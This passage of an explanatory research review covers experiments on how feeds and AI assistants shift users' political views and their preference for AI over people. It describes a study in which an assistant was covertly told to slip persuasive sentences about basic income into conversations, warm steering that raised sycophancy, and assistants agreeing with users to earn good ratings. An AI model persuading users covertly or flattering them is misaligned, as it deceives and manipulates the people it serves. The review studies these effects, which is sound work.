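The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender changed what it showed them afterwards. Two findings support this:

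- **The mix of recommendations changed.** In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% relative to its usual level and the share of anime by 2.5%, while current affairs and books lost ground. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most.
- **Live-stream viewing did not change.** Live streams were outside the recommender that the campaign altered. If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more live streams too.

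Users also became more likely to play the videos the recommender offered them. The researchers think better matching of individual videos to users is a more likely explanation than a lasting advertising effect, because the increase was not concentrated in subjects related to celebrities. They can't rule out advertising completely.

Other results fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of gaming videos, which is odd if the recommender had detected a hidden demand for celebrities. The researchers also expected the biggest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so if the campaign got people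 into the habit of staying up late, that alone might have changed the mix of videos they saw.

The platform could test the explanation by excluding campaign-week data when it trains the recommender for a random half of the treated users. If the recommender's learning caused the lasting increase, that half should return to normal sooner.

This experiment measured viewing, not beliefs, but the same process could affect research on beliefs. If a week of political clips leads the recommender to keep showing Dana politics, a survey two months later will also reflect the effect of those later clips. A log of what she saw after the experiment would help separate their effect from any lasting effect of the first week's clips.

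### What randomising individuals misses

All these experiments randomised individuals, so they could miss effects that spread from one user to another. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform introduced them for everyone. People who became less hostile might share less hostile posts with their friends, and creators might change what they make to suit the new ranking.

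Suppose a ranking directly reduces each user's hostility by 0.03 SD, and a user's hostility also falls by 0.3 SD for every 1 SD drop in the average hostility of the people they follow. If a trial's participants are scattered across the country, almost everyone they follow still has the old ranking, so the trial measures only the direct effect of 0.03 SD. If everyone had the new ranking, the effect would be 0.03 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.043 SD.

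Individual trials can also miss changes in the structure of a debate, such as whether different groups pay attention to the same sources. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, study this with a simulation fitted to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. It covers several thousand very active users each month and the 75 to 90 politicians, parties and news outlets whose posts they retweeted, which the researchers call leaders. The expected number of times a user retweets a leader in a month is

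posts the user sees × share of them from that leader × probability of retweeting each one

For example, if 5% of the 200 posts someone sees come from one newspaper, and they retweet a tenth of those, they would retweet the newspaper once. A change to the recommender alters the share of posts from each leader, while a campaign that teaches people to recognise misinformation would alter the probability of retweeting.

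To simulate a chronological feed, Pisani and colleagues showed each user only leaders the user had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those leaders posted. Users then spread their attention more evenly, by the equivalent of about one extra leader each. Segregation, which measures how far the leaders' audiences divide into separate groups, fell in every simulation. When only 10% of users had the chronological feed, segregation fell in 86% of simulations. Educational videos about misinformation and prompts to think about accuracy had almost no effect on segregation, but they applied only to posts from untrustworthy sources.

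Pisani and colleagues present this as a collective effect that individual experiments aren't designed to detect. A debate can become less segregated without a change in the average attitude that a survey measures. But the simulation doesn't include influence between users. It holds the leaders' posting fixed, starts each month from the real data for the month before, and never lets a user retweet a new leader. It therefore can't show X's algorithm introducing people to accounts they then follow, which is the main way the algorithm may have had a lasting effect. It also models retweets, so it provides no evidence about beliefs.

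A more direct test would randomise whole communities of connected users, so that most of the people a participant follows have the same feed. Outside researchers can rarely do this on the largest platforms. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run their own feeds for real users. Researchers could then control the ranking and record everything the feed showed, without asking a company for permission. But most people still use the older platforms, and Bluesky's users may respond differently.

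## Experiments on assistants and political beliefs

An assistant mostly responds to what its users bring up, whereas a feed can show political clips to people who never asked for them. An assistant's influence on its users' political beliefs therefore depends on how often politics comes up, as well as how persuasive the assistant is when it does. Most experiments measure only persuasiveness.

### What one conversation does

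*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

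Newer models are also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in an experiment that chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation and found that an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size.

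These figures don't fit the constant rate of fading assumed in the earlier example of twenty sessions. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. With repeated use, these lasting parts could keep adding up, but only if later conversations left as much behind as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

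Other studies have followed people for shorter periods. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat about how the other party thinks left people 0.12 SD warmer towards that party a week later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that GPT-4 could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but not more confident. The GPT-4 result is some evidence against the worry that assistants entrench people's existing views, although it comes from a single conversation with an older model.

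All these experiments estimate the effect of a persuasive conversation given that one takes place. The researchers recruited people, chose the topic and told the model to argue. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment measures acceptance and guarantees reception. In ordinary use, the average effect is

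share of users who receive the message × average effect on those users

If a conversation moves people by 0.36 SD but only one user in twenty has such a conversation, the average shift across all users is 0.018 SD. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). The cost of reaching people makes the chatbot's advantage over traditional campaigning much smaller than the low price of generating text might suggest. Simon cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning.

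### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured reception and acceptance together. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited participants by emailing nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used the assistant for four weeks and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip. They could import a summary of their preferences from the assistant they already used. These four weeks gave participants time to get used to the new assistant before it tried to persuade them, and their average trust in it rose slightly.

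The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Told to argue against the user's view of basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
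| Open | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view of basic income |

The researchers covertly instructed the assistant to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income where they fitted naturally. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose. For participants with neutral views, they picked a side at random.

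Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians rarely discuss it, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money.

After eight weeks, the covert group's attitudes had moved 0.034 SD in the intended direction compared with the other two groups combined, whose assistants had been identical up to then. The result is statistically significant by the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or with one twice as large as the estimate.

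The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much as the covert assistant did. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, the open conversation raised the percentage of people on the side the chatbot argued for by 21 points, while the covert assistant's effect was 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7).

The tenfold difference is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last seen an argument about basic income days or weeks before the final survey. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 experiments, it would be 0.14 SD, about four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

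Their data also suggest that the effect fades. Among people who had a conversation where basic income could come up in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. Among those who had one in the previous week, it was 0.059 SD. The researchers warn against interpreting these estimates causally, because participants' behaviour during the trial determined their subgroup.

Participants answered one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys during the trial. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend, and none was significant. The effect therefore probably did not build up quickly, but the surveys could not have detected slow growth. An effect that rose steadily to 0.034 SD over eight weeks would grow by about 0.004 SD a week, while each weekly estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD.

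### Could the assistant persuade at all?

A weak model or a badly written instruction could also have produced a small effect, so Velez and colleagues tested both before the trial. They asked 1,000 people on a survey recruitment site to each have one conversation with one of the two models behind the assistant. When the models argued about basic income, DeepSeek V3.2 moved attitudes by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD, compared with a conversation on another subject.

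The researchers tested a similar covert instruction during the four weeks of ordinary use. For nine days, the assistant either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account, and the researchers paid participants to bring the subject up. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer significant. The researchers did not preregister this test, but it suggests that a covert instruction can shift attitudes when people actually discuss the topic.

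Dropout doesn't explain the small effect either. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, and respondents in the three groups had similar recorded characteristics.

### How rarely the topic came up

Participants in the covert group had more than 92,000 conversations during the trial, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter the topic, but only a third had after five weeks.

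For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to a daily digest and suggested economic topics on the platform's home page. By the end of the trial, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

Exposure also depended on which side the assistant argued. Opponents of basic income, whom it tried to move towards the policy, had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, while supporters, whom it tried to move against the policy, had 1.8, because arguments in favour were easier to fit in naturally. The estimated effects were 0.057 SD for opponents and 0.022 SD for supporters. The open conversation moved supporters more than it moved opponents, so supporters weren't harder to persuade in general.

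In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants had about 2.2 of these covert conversations each, so the average participant saw very roughly 120 words about basic income in eight weeks, about half as many as in one open conversation. The trial is therefore a good test of what this instruction does in ordinary use, but a weak test of what happens when an assistant argues with someone every week.

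### The effect on people who saw a mention

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over people who never encountered the topic. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the whole effect must come from the other 60%:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 SD

This is the same calculation as the earlier one for hostile conversations with a rude chatbot, and it depends on similar assumptions:

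- **The instruction worked only through mentions of basic income.** This would be false if it also changed how the assistant discussed poverty or taxes without naming the policy.
- **Without the instruction, the assistant would almost never have raised the topic.** If it had done so for 5% of the comparison groups, the divisor would be 0.55 instead of 0.60.
- **Exposure was as common among people who answered the final survey as among everyone else.** The 60% covers the whole covert group, but the 0.034 comes only from respondents.

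The researchers' own preregistered version avoids the third assumption. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing by 0.51 gives 0.068 SD (0.000 to 0.136). But this version assumes that a mention had no effect unless the assistant argued its assigned side.

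Both answers are about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD, so rare exposure explains only part of the gap. The mentions were also short, and time had passed since people saw them, which probably explains much of the rest.

### Why the trial doesn't show the effect of a larger dose

Dividing by 0.60 gives the average effect for everyone who saw a mention, whether they saw one or ten. It doesn't show whether ten mentions would have a larger effect than one.

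Velez and colleagues predicted how often each participant would give the assistant an opening to persuade them by replaying that person's pre-trial conversations with the covert instruction switched on. During the trial, participants in the top third for predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But the covert instruction's effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings.

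That is evidence against a strong dose effect, but it isn't conclusive. Assignment to the covert group is random within each third, but the thirds contain different kinds of people. Someone who often asks about jobs and benefits may already have thought hard about basic income and be hard to persuade, which could hide a real dose effect. The difference in dose was also only about one conversation.

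Comparing people who saw many mentions with people who saw few would be worse, because the topics users raised affected how many mentions they saw. Suppose a participant loses her job in week three. She asks about unemployment benefits, which gives the assistant a chance to mention basic income, and losing her job also makes her more sympathetic to it. The comparison would then attribute to the mentions a change that the job loss caused. A mention can also lead her to ask about welfare policy later, which makes her choice of topics a time-varying confounder, like Dana's clicks. A dose-response estimate would therefore need g-methods.

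The trial's logs contain much of the data those methods require. Each participant had about 18 conversations with an opening to mention basic income, and the covert assistant did so in about 11% of them. The researchers could rerun the assistant on each conversation to estimate the probability of a mention, then use inverse probability weighting to compare people who had similar openings but saw different numbers of mentions. The weights would have to vary between people. If everyone had 18 openings and an 11% chance of a mention at each, only 12% of the covert group would have seen no mentions, but 40% saw none.

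A new trial could make the analysis easier by randomising, at each opening, whether the assistant mentions the policy. In this design, called a micro-randomised trial, the probability of a mention at each opening would be known.

### How far the result extends

Some features of the trial probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and changed the platform to encourage economic topics. They also picked an issue on which views should be easy to change. They would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue, partly because fewer conversations would touch on it. Only 0.3% of conversations on the platform were about immigration, and 0.04% were about abortion.

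Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. The instruction allowed only passing mentions, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant.

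The assistant also always argued against the user's view. An assistant that agrees with whatever its users suspect, as Claude did in some of the conversations described earlier, might change beliefs differently. It wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the topic, because users bring it up themselves.

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be less able to persuade people covertly than many fear, and that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. A company could have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained instruction, the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and was 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it, although both groups sent about the same number of messages during the trial. Outsiders could also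 look for covert persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

The strongest reply is that small effects could matter across many users and issues. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. Suppose 30% of voters use the same assistant, and it moves 1% of them from one side of a ballot proposal to the other. The margin would change by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide some votes. However, the trial's estimate of a 1-point change is too imprecise to rule out zero, and the researchers expect less movement in a high-profile election.

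Small shifts on many issues can also amount to a larger shift in a person's overall politics. Suppose an assistant moved views on ten issues by 0.034 SD each, all in a liberal direction, and that answers on any two issues had a correlation of 0.3. An index averaging the ten would move by 0.056 SD, because averages vary less between people than single answers do. That is about half the shift that seven weeks of X's algorithm produced. But an assistant that raised each of ten issues as often as this one raised basic income could bring up politics in up to a third of its conversations, which would be much harder to hide from users and auditors.

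## Experiments on assistants and users' preferences for AI or people

Every conversation with an assistant gives a user some idea of what it is like to confide in a machine, whereas an assistant can influence her politics only when politics comes up. Over months, these conversations could change whom she turns to for company and advice. Researchers have studied such changes in four randomised trials lasting between five days and four weeks.

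### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the motivation to seek it out or continue it). The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less and less while craving them as much as ever. If assistants had this effect, users' ratings of their conversations would be a poor measure of how attached they were becoming.

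Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for such a separation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences. To do this, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's replies in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. They randomly assigned each participant one of five doses, which were multiples of the vector ranging from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

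Steering keeps the exposure stable because users can't easily change the model's style by asking. When simulated users asked for a different style, steered models changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that had only written instructions changed by about 4 points. But the vector used to increase warmth also raised the model's sycophancy (its tendency to tell users what they want to hear) from 37% to 89% on a standard test, over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The effects of warmth in this trial therefore include the effects of being agreed with.

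Participants rated how engaging each conversation was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at every session, so this is good evidence that the effect of warmth on liking shrinks with repeated use.

Kirk and colleagues describe two processes behind the change: ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. However, the trial identifies only the difference between these trends. If answering the same question every day lowered everyone's ratings by 0.1 points per session, the trends without that effect would be −0.07 and +0.29, and the gap would have closed mainly because people came to rate the cold versions higher.

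The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt at the end of each week that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, faster at higher doses. The published estimates imply that the gap between warm and cold versions grew from about 4.7 points in the first week to 7.4 in the fourth.

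This is some evidence that attachment accumulates, but the faster rise at higher doses is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the overall rise came mostly in the final week. By then, people were about to lose the assistant for good, so they might have reported more sadness even if they were no more attached than before.

The warm versions also raised how likely people said they were to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). This effect peaked at a dose of 0.5, because the warmest version put some people off. A month with a warm version rather than a cold one made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health (0.00 SD) or social health (0.04 SD).

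Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with the warm versions. They classified participants only by the direction of each change, so the 23% includes people whose feelings barely changed.

### One session compared with a month

In a parallel trial, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again a month later. At the end of their last session, participants in both trials could choose to spend a little longer saying goodbye to the assistant. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session.

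That suggests accumulation but doesn't establish it, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise people between the two trials. They recruited both groups from the same pool and acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations with a chatbot may already be more inclined to say goodbye to one.

Comparing the effect of warmth in the two trials is somewhat safer, because both trials randomised it. A month after a single session, interest in AI companionship was 1.3 points higher among people who had used the warm version than among those who had used the cold one, a difference that was not significant. After the month of sessions, the difference was 5.8 points. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have reacted to warmth in the same way, but not that they were alike at the start.

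Even so, the published figures suggest that the difference between 5.8 and 1.3 is only borderline statistically significant. The month-long group also answered on the day of its last session, whereas the other group answered a month after its only session. The larger effect could mean that the effects of twenty sessions add up, or only that the last session was more recent.

### Agreeable assistants and other people

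In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI assistant's agreement with users affects their relationships. In the longest of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an agreeable assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could be harmful.

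Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assistant and to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the preference for friends and family was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller with the agreeable assistant than with the neutral one. People with the agreeable assistant were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD), although they spent about as much time with others. The researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome.

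Neither result relies on the group without an assistant, which answered only the first and last surveys. The trial therefore shows that the two assistants affected satisfaction differently, but not which one caused the difference. The agreeable assistant may have made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied.

The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. If it had instead accumulated by an equal amount each week, with nothing fading, an average gap of 0.37 points would have meant gaps of about 0.19 after the first week, 0.37 after the second and 0.56 after the third. An early, lasting shift suggests that people formed an opinion of the assistant within a few conversations and kept it. Ibrahim and colleagues say it remains open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or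 years.

One of their single-conversation studies also found a shift of similar size on a related question. After talking with an agreeable assistant, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 SD). The outcomes differ too much to compare directly, but the result is another reason not to assume that twelve conversations have twelve times the effect of one.

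### Explanations that rest on mediation

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to explain why the agreeable assistant had these effects, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 59% of the shift in advice-seeking to feeling understood by the assistant, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards.

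These shares add up to 141%, so the three variables can't be separate routes. People who feel understood probably also find a conversation helpful and enjoy it, so an analysis of any one variable includes some of the influence of the others.

The researchers randomised the assistant but not the mediators, so the link between a mediator and the outcome can be confounded. Suppose an agreeable assistant raises people's sense of being understood by 0.5 points and their preference for AI advice by 0.4 points, but feeling understood doesn't affect the preference. Suppose also that half the participants are fond of chatbots and, whichever assistant they get, score 2 points higher than the others on feeling understood and 0.8 points higher on preference.

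Among people with the same assistant, each extra point of feeling understood then goes with 0.4 extra points of preference. Multiplying this by the assistant's effect on feeling understood gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. This suggests that half of the assistant's 0.4-point effect on preference passes through feeling understood, when in fact none of it does.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41% of the reduction in social satisfaction to a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by the assistant and by other humans. Another weakness of this explanation is that feeling understood by other people is closely related to being satisfied with one's social life. A quarrel with a friend could lower both, regardless of what the assistant said.

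In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had participants either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the Replika users, those who wanted more social contact at the start attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and those who attributed more human qualities to it reported larger effects on their social lives. They conclude that seeing the chatbot as human-like leads it to influence users' relationships with other people.

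People who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot also reported that it had larger effects on their social lives, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was also positive for the word games, at 0.33, so part of each correlation may simply reflect people who choose high numbers on any scale.

A better test would randomise the mediator as directly as possible. For example, one assistant could show that it understood the user's problem without agreeing with her plan, and another could agree with the plan but show little understanding. If only the first assistant shifted preferences towards AI, that would support the explanation based on feeling understood.

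### A month of personal conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whom they would turn to. Their fourth study uses the 28-day ChatGPT trial of 981 participants that Fang and colleagues had already reported. The two papers describe different outcomes of the same trial, so any agreement between them is not a replication.

Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a person or both for talking about personal issues. The results depended on which topics the researchers had assigned for the daily conversations:

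| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.0 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one (2.1 to 4.4), and 2.3 times as high in the group that chose its own topics (1.6 to 3.3). Although participants could choose both AI and a person, the odds of choosing a person were 44% lower in the personal group than in the non-personal one.

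The first figures in the table show that, before the trial, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. These figures are a warning sign because, if the three groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce differences this large only about once in 300 trials.

Selective dropout is a possible cause. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the researchers excluded people who missed too many tasks or surveys. People who dislike chatbots may be more likely to give up when asked to discuss their private lives with one, which would leave the personal group with more people who were open to AI. Adjusting for participants' initial answers removes only part of this bias, because people who were open to AI may also have been easier to win over.

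The result is still some evidence despite the imbalance. If the personal group had started high by chance, its figure would probably have fallen afterwards, but it rose by 11.6 percentage points. An analysis of everyone assigned a topic, including those who later stopped, would be more convincing.

Fang and colleagues' results from the same trial are harder to interpret. They found that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both estimates adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment affected. People spent 5.1 minutes a day with it when assigned personal topics and 6.0 when free to choose. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can make the randomised groups no longer comparable, as adjusting for clicks did in the two-week example. The trial also didn't measure dependence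 until people had used the chatbot for a week, so the dependence estimate misses any change during that week.

Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI to people at the end of the study. The researchers did not randomise validation, and people who already trusted the chatbot probably told it more about their feelings, which gave it more to validate.

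The month-long trial measured this preference only twice, so it can't show whether the shift grew. Two shorter experiments suggest that much of the shift could happen after a single conversation. In these, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. This gap of about 25 percentage points is larger than any change in the month-long trial. However, people answered immediately, and some of the gap may be due to disappointment with the strangers, since those who had wanted to talk to a person found their partner less supportive than they had expected.

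### Changes that every group shares

*Tailored to you* followed 992 people who asked an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The assistant remembered earlier conversations in one group, had a profile based on a survey in another, and had no personal information in the third. The rises described earlier, in closeness (0.15 points per session) and in perceived competence and usefulness (0.14 each), were about equally fast in all three groups. Participants noticed the personalisation, so a failure to notice it can't explain the similar trends. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving the model a memory had little effect on most outcomes.

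The researchers attribute the changes shared across groups to repeated exposure, but they can't confirm this without a group that had no assistant. The lack of this comparison matters most for their finding that people in every group except the one with survey-based profiles became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

Suppose comfort with asking friends falls by 0.30 points over the five days in every group that uses an assistant. Events that week might account for 0.05 points of the fall, answering daily questions about one's relationships for 0.10, and using an assistant for 0.15. Comparing the personalised and ordinary assistants would show no difference, while comparing the first day with the last would show a fall of 0.30, twice the effect of use. In a group that answered the same surveys without an assistant, comfort would fall by 0.15 points. Subtracting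 that from the fall in the other groups would give the correct effect of use, 0.15 points.

The results also depend on what the comparison group does. People who spend twenty minutes a day thinking about a difficult relationship may change how they feel about their friends, whether or not they use an assistant. Having a comparison group write about the same topics in a diary would help separate the effect of the assistant from that of the topics. A diary group can't provide a comparison for closeness to the assistant, because people can't report how close they feel to an assistant they have never used.

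The comparison between groups is more reliable. People whose assistant had a survey-based profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than people with the ordinary assistant. The difference for asking friends was similar (0.25 points) but not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the analysis covers only people who completed all five sessions. About 10% of those who started did not finish, at similar rates in each group.

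Guingrich and Graziano's trial shows how a comparison group without AI can help. On days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than people who played word games (about 1.95 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21, the difference was no longer significant, so a single survey at the end would have missed it. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. But only 155 people completed the trial, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, over twice the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found.

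Studies with only one group are the hardest to interpret. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their ratings of the new chatbot began to resemble those of their own companions. The participants may have been forming a relationship with it, or they may have settled into answering the same questions in the same way.

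### Comparing the four trials

| Trial | Length | Randomised comparison | Group without AI | Outcome | Evidence of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, about 20 sessions | Warm or cold assistant | None during the month; a separate trial gave one session | Liking, attachment, interest in AI companionship | Advantage in liking shrank; attachment gap grew, though the evidence is borderline |
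| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | Agreeable or neutral assistant | Yes, but surveyed only at the start and end | Preferred source of advice, social satisfaction | Shift in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted |
| Shi and colleagues, Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, daily use | Personal, non-personal or free choice of topics | None | Preferred partner for personal issues; loneliness and dependence | Preferred partner measured only at the start and end |
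| *Tailored to you* | 5 days, 5 sessions | Two kinds of personalisation or none | None | Closeness, comfort asking for advice | Closeness rose equally in all groups |

The trials also define effect sizes differently. Ibrahim and colleagues report a 0.19 SD shift in advice-seeking, dividing the shift by how much people's average answers differ from one another. *Tailored to you* also reports 0.19 SD, for the rise in closeness per session, but divides by the variation that remains after accounting for each person's usual level and trend. That variation is usually smaller, which makes the same change look larger, so the two figures don't represent equal changes.

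Effects that grow with repeated use are easiest to see in how people feel about the assistant. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt increasingly understood by it, and more quickly so if it was agreeable, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Most of their shift towards preferring AI for advice happened early on, however, which suggests that this growing feeling didn't cause it.

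## When a measured shift counts as manipulation

An experiment can show that a system changed people's minds without showing that it manipulated them. Suppose three assistants each raise Dana's support for tighter borders by 0.3 points over a month. The first answers her questions with accurate figures on border crossings. The second gives her only the figures that favour one side, because its operator told it to. The third agrees with whatever she suspects, because agreement earned good ratings in training. Most people would object only to the second and third.

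Teachers, doctors and newspapers also change people's minds, and people often want them to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that software that chooses maths exercises would be useless if it had no effect on what students believe. They therefore criticise earlier work that counted any significant change in preferences as manipulation.

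### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest four things to look for, without claiming that every case of manipulation must have all of them.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Evidence of this incentive includes what the developer rewarded, over how long a period, and whether users' beliefs or preferences affected the reward. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Looking only at the reward can also mislead an investigator, because a language model that learns by imitating internet text may copy manipulative passages even though its objective doesn't include influencing readers.

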